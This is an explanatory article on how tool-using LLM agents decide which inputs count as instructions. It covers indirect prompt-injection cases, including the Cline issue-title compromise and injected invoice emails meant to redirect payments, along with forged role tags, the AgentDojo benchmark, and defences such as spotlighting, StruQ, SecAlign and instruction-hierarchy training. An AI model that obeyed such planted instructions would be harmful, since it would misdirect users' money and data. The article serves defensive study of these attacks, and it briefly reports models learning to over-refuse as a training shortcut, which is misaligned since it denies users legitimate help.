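# Which inputs count as instructions in tool-using LLM pipelines: how trust is assigned, lost and enforced across agents, tools and retrieval

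## How a tool-using pipeline turns many sources into one text

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions that search the web, read a mailbox, run code or send money, and letting it call them in sequence until it finishes a job. An agent works for somebody, but much of the text it reads comes from other sources, such as the sender of an email, the owner of a web page or another company's software. The agent should treat some of the text it reads as instructions and the rest only as information.

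The two are hard to tell apart mainly because they reach the model joined together. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, gathers the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, passages from stored documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents, and combines them into one text, the context. The model receives the context as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes all the sources as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

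### One request through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes in detail the harness of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. The context starts with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, a description of every available tool and base instructions for the model. The harness then adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions it has collected on the user's behalf, and a note of the current folder. The user's request follows, for example to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

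The model can either write a reply to the user, which ends the turn, or propose a tool call, which is a short structured text with the name of a function and the values to pass to it. The harness, rather than the model, executes the function, appends the result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model, which may propose another call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, so that OpenAI can reuse earlier computation. A sentence the agent read at its third step is therefore still in the context at its fortieth, unless the harness has compressed the history to save room.

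Pipelines for office work often have two further sources. A retrieval step searches a store of documents and pastes the passages it finds into the context. A large job may also go to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents, each with its own context. Whatever a sub-agent writes back enters the orchestrator's context as more text.

### Roles and role tokens

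The harness gives each message a role. In Codex the roles are, from highest to lowest priority, system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's API reference also ties a message's role to a hierarchy of instructions. Model developers publish such rankings and train models to apply them.

But a message's role doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Codex puts its note about the current folder under the user role, although the user typed none of it. OpenAI's interface treats a bare string of text as the user's by default, whoever wrote it. In Codex, tool results are a separate kind of item, each with a number that links it to the call that produced it. A program can use that number to confirm that a text came from the mail tool, but not to tell whether a supplier or a fraudster wrote the mail.

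Special tokens mark where each message starts, which role it has and where it ends. As Yeung (2026) explains in *Inside the Prompt*, these tokens have reserved numbers. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 ordinary tokens might reserve the numbers from 128,001 upward. Software converts the content of each message into ordinary tokens before joining the messages with the reserved ones, so if an outsider types the characters of a role mark into an email, they become ordinary tokens, not reserved ones. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the genuine opening of a system message takes three tokens, while the same characters typed as plain text take thirteen.

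After its first round of training, a model just continues whatever text it receives, and role marks have no special effect. Developers then train it further on many conversations in the marked format, until it answers users instead of completing their sentences. The model therefore learns from examples how role marks affect the output, and what it learns is imprecise. Yeung reports that many models respond to typed imitations of the marks much as they do to real ones, even though the token numbers differ.

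### Why prompts have no prepared statement

Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers solved with prepared statements. A website that looks up customers might paste the name from a web form into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An attacker could then type characters that ended the name and began a new command. With a prepared statement, the program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name. The database parses the command, which settles its structure, and then puts the name into the slot. Because the database doesn't parse the name as part of the command, it treats any characters there as part of the name.

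Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, identify the obstacle to copying this: natural language has no grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell code from values. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, attributes the problem to the fact that a model only ever predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Role tokens separate the messages cleanly at encoding, but the model then puts role tokens, instructions and email text through the same computation, whereas a database engine's code handles commands and values differently. Role tokens therefore make some continuations more likely than others but cannot rule any out.

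David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as prepared statements fixed SQL injection. This is a claim about guarantees. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the structure of the model rules out a guarantee, but that this doesn't mean training and filtering always fail. A model might ignore planted commands nearly every time, and whether that is enough depends on what the agent is able to do when the model obeys one.

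Separating instructions from data was also easier in SQL because a website's programmer knows beforehand that a customer's name is only a name. But an agent's user may well want it to act on what it reads, for example to install a program by following the steps in the manual. If no outside text could influence the agent's actions, it could not follow those steps.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

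Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's turn. In an indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and plants instructions in material the agent will read while working. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Narisetty and colleagues treat only the system prompt and the user's direct input as trusted, which leaves retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files, emails, stored memory and the earlier output of other agents as possible entry points for an attacker.

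In February 2026, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection and a second flaw to obtain credentials for publishing the coding tool Cline, according to the AI Incident Database. The actor put the injected text in the title of an issue report, targeting the AI workflow that sorted Cline's incoming reports. The actor then used the credentials to publish a release that installed a separate AI agent on users' machines. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Cline withdrew the release and revoked the credential the same day, eight days after a security researcher had publicly disclosed the weakness.

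Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permissions and those of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

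An agent is in much the same position because it combines permissions lent by a company with a name, address or account number supplied in a stranger's text. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so a name alone grants no access. David C doubts that any remedy can be as complete for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair the compiler, but in his view they can only make a model's confusion rarer and limit the damage it does.

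The damage can be to confidentiality, when information reaches people who should not have it, or to integrity, when people without authority alter data or actions. Willison's "lethal trifecta" concerns confidentiality. An attacker can steal data from an agent that can read private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Integrity can fail whenever untrusted text influences an action with consequences. For example, an agent could send a payment to the wrong account without leaking any private data. The question of which inputs count as instructions is therefore primarily about integrity.

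### An invoice to pay

In an invented example, a bookkeeper tells her company's accounts assistant to pay a supplier's invoice if it matches the purchase order. The assistant, an orchestrator, fetches the invoice from the mailbox and the order from the company's records, and gives both to a sub-agent to compare. The sub-agent reports that they match. The orchestrator then proposes a call to the payment tool, with an amount and a bank account, and the harness runs it.

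But an attacker has added a line to the invoice that names a bank account that isn't the supplier's. If that account number ends up in the payment call, the attacker gets the money instead of the supplier, even though every tool worked as intended.

The assistant has to use the untrusted invoice because only the invoice shows what the supplier is charging this time, perhaps for a part delivery with freight on top. The purchase order records what the company agreed to buy and at what price. The invoice must therefore supply the amount, within what the order allows, but must have no influence on the payee, which comes from the company's own supplier records. A rule that sorts whole documents into trusted and untrusted cannot allow the invoice to set one value while preventing it from affecting the other.

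The planted line does not have to be a command, either. An account number is normal on an invoice, so a filter that looks for text giving orders to the agent may not flag it. The sub-agent may also pass the number to the orchestrator in its report, with no sign that it came from an email.

Fraudsters have already tried something close to this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of false invoices that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The invoices were for about $88,000 each and were addressed mostly to financial controllers. Besides the usual deceptions for human readers, the messages carried injected instructions for any AI agent that might process the inbox. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten frontier models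 to bypass policies set by users and lift spending caps.

### What AgentDojo measures

Much of the research on defending tool-using agents reports results on one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments with working tools and realistic data. Each environment includes user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for instance in an email or on a web page. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

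| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code scores each run by checking the environment afterwards, for example to see whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The attack success rate is the share of the 629 security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so one percentage point is about six cases. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 security cases in which the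 agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.

An attack success rate can mislead on its own. An agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero but is useless. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. The rate also varies with how much of what the agent reads the attacker controls. Against GPT-4o, it reached 92% in the Slack environment, where outsiders write much of what the tools return, while one injection task in the travel environment never succeeded.

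Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite coding tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These attacks were adaptive, meaning the attackers adjusted their text to the system they were targeting. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues object that most published scores for defences outside the model still come from a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed.

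The invoice case resembles the benchmark's harder pairs. In 17% of the security cases, the tools required for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, so removing the other tools does not stop it. An assistant that must pay an invoice needs the payment tool, which is also the only tool the attacker needs.

AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models from six providers. The original had 629 pairs of user and injection tasks, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900, so percentages from different years may come from different sets of cases.

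## Published rules on whose instructions count

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its family of models, are published descriptions of intended behaviour, including whose instructions the models should follow. The Spec sets out what a model should do when instructions conflict but omits implementation details such as token formats, and OpenAI relies on training to produce the behaviour. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It admits that training can lag behind the text, miss unusual situations or generalise in unintended ways.

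### OpenAI's chain of command

The current version of the Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

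OpenAI calls the ranking the chain of command. It has five levels of authority and, below them, a class of text with none. OpenAI (2025) defines them in the October 2025 edition:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's own system messages | Root |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
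| User | User messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, such as style | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text | These count only if a higher level delegates authority to them |

To determine which instructions apply, the model should first collect the candidates, which are the instructions in the Spec itself and those in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any candidate that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake. Text in a tool result becomes a candidate only if an applicable instruction gives it authority.

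Having no authority is different from having the lowest rank. If tool results ranked last, the model would have to follow any instruction in an email that no higher-ranked party had contradicted. For example, an email could tell the model to send the supplier list to a stranger, and a bookkeeper who only asked for an invoice to be paid has probably not thought to forbid that. The Spec's first version, from 2024, ranked tools last, below platform, developer and user. But *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes a rule that the model must treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default.

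The system role is good evidence of who wrote a message, because only OpenAI can supply system messages. Roles lower in the chain of command are weaker evidence. OpenAI uses the user role for what end users type and as a "catch-all" for other data that the model is meant to receive. Marking part of a message as untrusted text removes that part's authority, but the developer has to add the mark. Developers can also submit assistant messages that the model never generated, which is a good reason to give the assistant role no authority.

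The October 2026 revision also makes manipulation by third parties a risk category of its own, as Mowshowitz notes. The 2025 text listed it as one cause of "misaligned goals". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new section on memories, earlier conversations and tool results. Preferences the model infers from such material may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above.

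### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, defines principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. They are Anthropic, operators (companies and individuals who build products on Claude, mostly through the system prompt) and users. Other people in a conversation, other parties' AI agents, and inputs such as documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions from these sources as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should consider that the email contains them when it works out what its principals want.

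The two companies have nearly the same rule for ordinary tool output, but they differ over how firmly to rank the parties above it. Anthropic asks Claude to trust its principals in roughly the order given, but says this is not a strict hierarchy. Operators cannot remove certain protections for users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. An operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour also loses some of Claude's trust, and Claude need not do whatever Anthropic asks. In OpenAI's system, a developer's instruction outranks a user's regardless of how the developer has behaved, unless a root or system rule overrides it.

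The practical gap is smaller than this suggests, since OpenAI can protect users with root and system rules that no developer can override. OpenAI puts its exceptions in the highest-ranked rules, while Anthropic leaves more of them to Claude's judgement. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened this difference. OpenAI defends its approach on grounds of human autonomy. It says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

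Each approach has a security weakness. Under a strict ranking, a developer's bad instruction prevails whenever no higher rule covers it. An attacker can target a ranking that depends on how the parties behave, because text that misrepresents an operator's conduct might change how much Claude trusts the operator. OpenAI tries to rule out this kind of manipulation by stating that lower-level content, including moral and logical appeals, should not influence how the model interprets higher-level rules. Anthropic addresses one version of the problem, impersonation, by telling Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

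### Orchestrators, sub-agents and other parties' agents

OpenAI handles delegation mainly through a scope, which is an agreement with the user about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Every scope has a time limit. The assistant may start sub-agents only if its instructions explicitly authorise it. If it delegates, it must make sure that the sub-agents, any third parties and their own sub-agents all work under the same scope and respect later changes, including a request to stop. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 text adds that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or reaching it indirectly.

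Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its sub-agents, so they should treat its messages as coming from a principal. The orchestrator should treat their replies only as information. In the invoice example, it can tell its sub-agent to compare two documents, but if the sub-agent reports that the supplier has a new bank account, the orchestrator should treat this as a claim to check. An agent working for the supplier would not be a principal. Under OpenAI's definitions, a sub-agent's report is also only information if the harness delivers it as a tool result.

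The constitution also says that if an agent passes on an approval it could not have given itself, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved the action. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, and nobody gains the power to approve something merely by being next in a chain of delegation. For example, an orchestrator that lacks permission to pay new suppliers does not gain it by telling a payment agent that the bookkeeper has agreed.

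### When the same text is data or an instruction

Treating a document's instructions as information requires a way to tell whether a text is an instruction, and grammar is a poor guide. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines instructions and data relative to the whole context. A message m in a context C has an instruction component, inst(m, C), the behaviour it asks for or rules out, and a data component, data(m, C), the content the model processes without acting on it. The instruction component can be empty.

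In their example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the email's instruction component is empty and the model should just report the question. If the user asks the model to respond to new emails, the same email carries an implied directive to reply with the release date. A filter given only the email cannot work out its instruction component, because that depends on what the user asked for.

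Each instruction component takes the privilege level of its message. From highest to lowest, Kariyappa and Suh use system, user, conversation history and tool. If S(C) is the set of all non-empty instruction components in the context, the active instructions are:

A(C) = { i in S(C) : no j in S(C) both outranks i and conflicts with i }

The instruction to reveal the release date conflicts with the system prompt, so the model should ignore that instruction and answer the email without the date.

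This formula still gives tool output some authority, at a low rank, so it seems to allow any planted instruction that nobody has forbidden. Kariyappa and Suh close this gap by defining a conflict to include any action outside the scope that higher-privilege principals have authorised. Under this definition, sending out the supplier list conflicts with a request to pay an invoice because the request doesn't cover it. The protection then depends heavily on how broadly the model interprets the scope of a short request.

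The split between instructions and data also fits values less well than orders. The amount on an invoice is ordinarily data, but the agent acts on it when it pays. A false account number might have an empty instruction component and still redirect the money, so a model could classify every sentence correctly and still pay a thief. According to KIberblick, the 2026 Spec includes almost this case. It says an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying when the bank details have changed. That rule doesn't depend on classification, but it works only if the agent has the old details and compares them with the new ones.

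### Hard cases

A user who tells an agent to follow a document gives its instructions some, but not all, of the user's own authority. Those instructions can't override a developer's or OpenAI's rules, just as a direct request from the user couldn't. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to apply the security procedures on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. Most of the page is ordinary policy, but it also includes steps to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point out these steps and ask for confirmation before changing anything. OpenAI's general rule is that when the origin of an instruction is unclear, the assistant should lean towards asking before any action that could cause harm or loss.

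The wiki example is easy because the planted steps obviously weaken security. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have overdetermined answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases, and that criticism could also apply to the older wiki example. If the attacker had changed only a server address, the page might have looked normal.

Pasted text can be mistaken for the user's own instructions even without any delegation. OpenAI describes a user who asks for an email summarising an article and pastes the article in without quotation marks. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for identity numbers and forward them to an outside address. The line is unquoted text in a user message, so ranking by role alone gives it the user's authority, which is wrong here. The assistant has to judge what the user intended. It is supposed to draft the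 summary and ask whether the user meant the rest.

A README, the file that explains how to install and use a program, usually reaches the agent as a tool result. If the user only wants to know what the program does, the setup steps are data. If the user asks the agent to install it, the request authorizes the agent to follow those steps, which the user often hasn't read. That authority covers only steps that serve the installation, such as fetching a required library, and not uploading the user's access keys. Even an agent that applies this rule perfectly places a good deal of trust in the README's author, a stranger who chooses the library and whose code may run during installation.

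Project instruction files, often called AGENTS.md, contain standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run a project's tests. Codex adds these files to the context under the user role, which gives them the user's authority no matter who wrote them. A project can have several, perhaps one for the whole project and another for a subfolder, and OpenAI's five authority levels don't determine which takes precedence.

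Skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Installing a skill delegates authority in advance for every later task that uses it. The agent's developer may have written the skill, or the user may have downloaded it from an unknown source, and a role label alone doesn't distinguish the two.

In a group chat, administrators, moderators and ordinary members all speak as users. Taken literally, OpenAI's rule that a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level would let any member cancel an administrator's instruction. A developer can prevent this by setting an order of precedence in a developer message. Anthropic's constitution explicitly allows an operator to tell Claude how to prioritise users, and to give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its resources. The model must then distinguish between speakers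 who share the user role.

### Many ranks within one role

The Johns Hopkins University study *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces several of these difficulties to role labels that developers fix during training and that give equal rank to everything under the same label. It proposes keeping the roles and adding finer ranks within them.

The harness wraps each instruction in a pair of text tags that carry a number. The prompt starts with a sentence instructing the model to follow as many instructions as possible and, where two conflict, to follow the one with the lower number, or the later one if the numbers are equal. In an alternative format, the higher number takes precedence, which makes it possible to fit a new rank between two existing ones, such as a moderator at 70 between an administrator at 82 and a member at 61. The harness, not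 the end user, assigns the numbers from what it knows about each source, under rules that the developer of the model or application has set.

To test whether models can follow such tags, Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, a model writes a short Python program while following style instructions on things like indentation and naming. Each coding task has 12 such instructions, all with different ranks, and about six should take precedence. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions to prompts from 46 real agents, with up to seven ranks per task. None of the conflicts is presented as an attack. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should take precedence and, in the coding tasks, writes a working program.

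The best of the thirteen models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite scores above 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with just two ranks. All thirteen models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

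The pass rates also understate how well models handle individual instructions. The agent tasks have about 13 winning constraints on average, so a model that satisfied each one 93% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 39% of the tasks. Errors in the benchmark also lower the maximum attainable score, which Zhang and colleagues put at 80% or more.

A separate comparison gives better evidence that the ranks themselves cause difficulty. It used versions of the coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 ranks but the same number of winning instructions. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model, between the 6-rank version, which had no conflicts, and the 12-rank version, which had up to 11. Prompts with more ranks also contained more instructions, which may account for some of the fall. More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding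 tasks from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort.

Models' scores also depended on how the tags expressed rank. When Zhang and colleagues switched from the format in which lower numbers take priority to the one in which higher numbers do, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Over the whole benchmark, they lost 5.3 and 4.3 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 4.1. Some effect is not surprising, because the switch reverses the rule as well as changing how the tags look.

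A stricter test kept the high-number format and changed each number by no more than three, without changing their order. The correct answer to every task stayed the same, and total scores moved by less than five points. But for five of the six models tested, at least 8% of the coding tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. In a system that relied on these tags, an irrelevant choice of number could determine whether an administrator's instruction prevailed in a particular case.

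Unlike role tokens, the tags are ordinary text, so anyone who can write into the context can type one with a high rank, unless the harness removes it first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but leave forged tags to later research. In their benchmark, they assume a trusted party assigned every rank.

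## Training and marking that teach models to rank sources

A ranking of sources has no effect unless the model can tell where each piece of text came from and treats it accordingly. Developers can mark the untrusted text, train the model to respect the marks, or both.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest methods change only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between the symbols. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode.

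Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, summarised the documents without any defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm to performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbol can type it too. They recommend datamarking as a minimum, and encoding only for the most capable models.

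The marks may work by disrupting planted instructions rather than by identifying where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for Google's Gemini that inserts a mark into emails every eight characters. This worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it but left the email clear enough to summarise.

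### Separate channels

The models in those tests had no training in respecting the marks. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) added that training. Its program takes the developer's instruction and the data as separate inputs and joins them with reserved tokens. It also repeatedly deletes any text in the data that could produce or closely imitate those tokens, until none is left.

They then fine-tuned a model on this format. Half of the training examples were ordinary. In most of the others, the data contained a second, unrelated instruction, sometimes after a fake answer that made the real task look finished. In every example, the correct response answered only the developer's instruction.

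Training cut the highest success rate of handwritten attacks on Llama-7B, a small open model, from 96% to no more than 1%. It was less effective against automated attacks. The success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model writes the injection, and only from 97% to 58% for GCG, which uses the target model's gradients to choose the injection's tokens. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

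Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to the training objective. If x is an input that contains an injection and y_w is the answer to the real instruction, StruQ minimises −log p(y_w | x). The model learns what to say but never sees what to avoid. SecAlign adds y_l, the answer to the planted instruction, and minimises:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

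Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely, relative to the original model. SecAlign cut the success rate of optimised attacks to mostly below 10%, less than a quarter of StruQ's rate.

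SecAlign training can make a model much worse at agent tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's context may be the user's request.

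Meta-SecAlign instead puts nearly half of the injections at the start of the data and uses the original model's answers as training targets. With these changes, Llama completed 84.5% of tasks, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% without a defence to 1.9%. The gain in completed tasks is specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call before training. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, is probably more typical. It completed 87.6% of tasks, down from 89.7%, and attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

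Both StruQ and SecAlign rely on the harness to identify trusted text. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues say their method offers no protection when the agent itself has to work out which part of its input to follow. An agent that installs a program by following a README has to do this.

### A mark on every token

Reserved tokens mark only the edges of a passage, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade over a long document. They attach the role to every token instead. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers known as an embedding. Wu and colleagues add a second vector that depends only on the role, so that token x_m with role h_m enters the model as:

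e_m = E_tok[x_m] + E_seg[h_m]

E_seg has one row each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output, which the model learns during fine-tuning. The application sets each piece of text's role, so an attacker can't change it by typing. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of up to 15.75% in resisting indirect injection.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embedding of every data token instead of adding to it. They split the embedding into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This gives the same word different embeddings as an instruction and as data, with no extra parameters to learn. They then fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks.

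Zverev and colleagues measure separation by putting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections in text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on attacks taken from the StruQ work.

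In the same tests, segment embeddings hardly improved on ordinary delimiters, which conflicts with what Wu and colleagues found. Attack examples in the training data don't obviously explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues reported gains with and without them. The reason may be that Zverev and colleagues gave their comparison model a written explanation of which part was data, which left less room for improvement. Either way, 28.1% is far too high for an assistant that makes payments. Marking every token gives the model the source from the first layer, but the model can still act on the text.

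### Training on conflicts between roles

StruQ has two channels, but real products have more kinds of source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking system, user and tool messages, and trained a model to apply the ranking when instructions conflicted. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini and later added a developer rank between system and user. The defence was only partial. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which existing, unadapted attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini 68% and 75% of the time.

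OpenAI's more recent training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) names three pitfalls. First, a model may understand the ranking but fail because the instructions are too complicated. Second, conflicts can be subtle, and the second model that judges the answers makes mistakes. Third, models find shortcuts, such as refusing anything that looks suspicious.

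Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) designed the training tasks in *IH-Challenge* to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple rule in a high-ranked message, such as a word the answer must contain or a PIN the model must never reveal. It also has an empty slot for a lower-ranked message and a short Python script that checks the answer. The attacker can write only in the slot, so the script's test stays valid whatever the attacker writes.

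Some tasks combine two to six rules, and others ask the model to extract an item from a message in a fixed format. Still others are harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that is described in the system message as not confidential, and the model fails these if it refuses.

During training, a second model, which has had no safety training, writes the message that fills the slot. It gets feedback on whether the message made the model being trained break the rule, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and the script scores each answer. As that model improves, only harder attacks still work.

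Guo and colleagues also write the ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set that the i-th role allows, starting with the highest:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if this set is not empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise

Lower-ranked instructions count whenever they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. Taken literally, this rule gives tool results some authority, though little, whereas the Model Spec gives them none.

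The training turned GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, into an internal version called GPT-5 Mini-R. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust (attacks from an online game), developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Conversations with developer–user conflict | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conversations with system–user conflict | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conversations with system–developer conflict | 0.86 | 0.86 |
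| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TensorTrust, avoiding needless refusals | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

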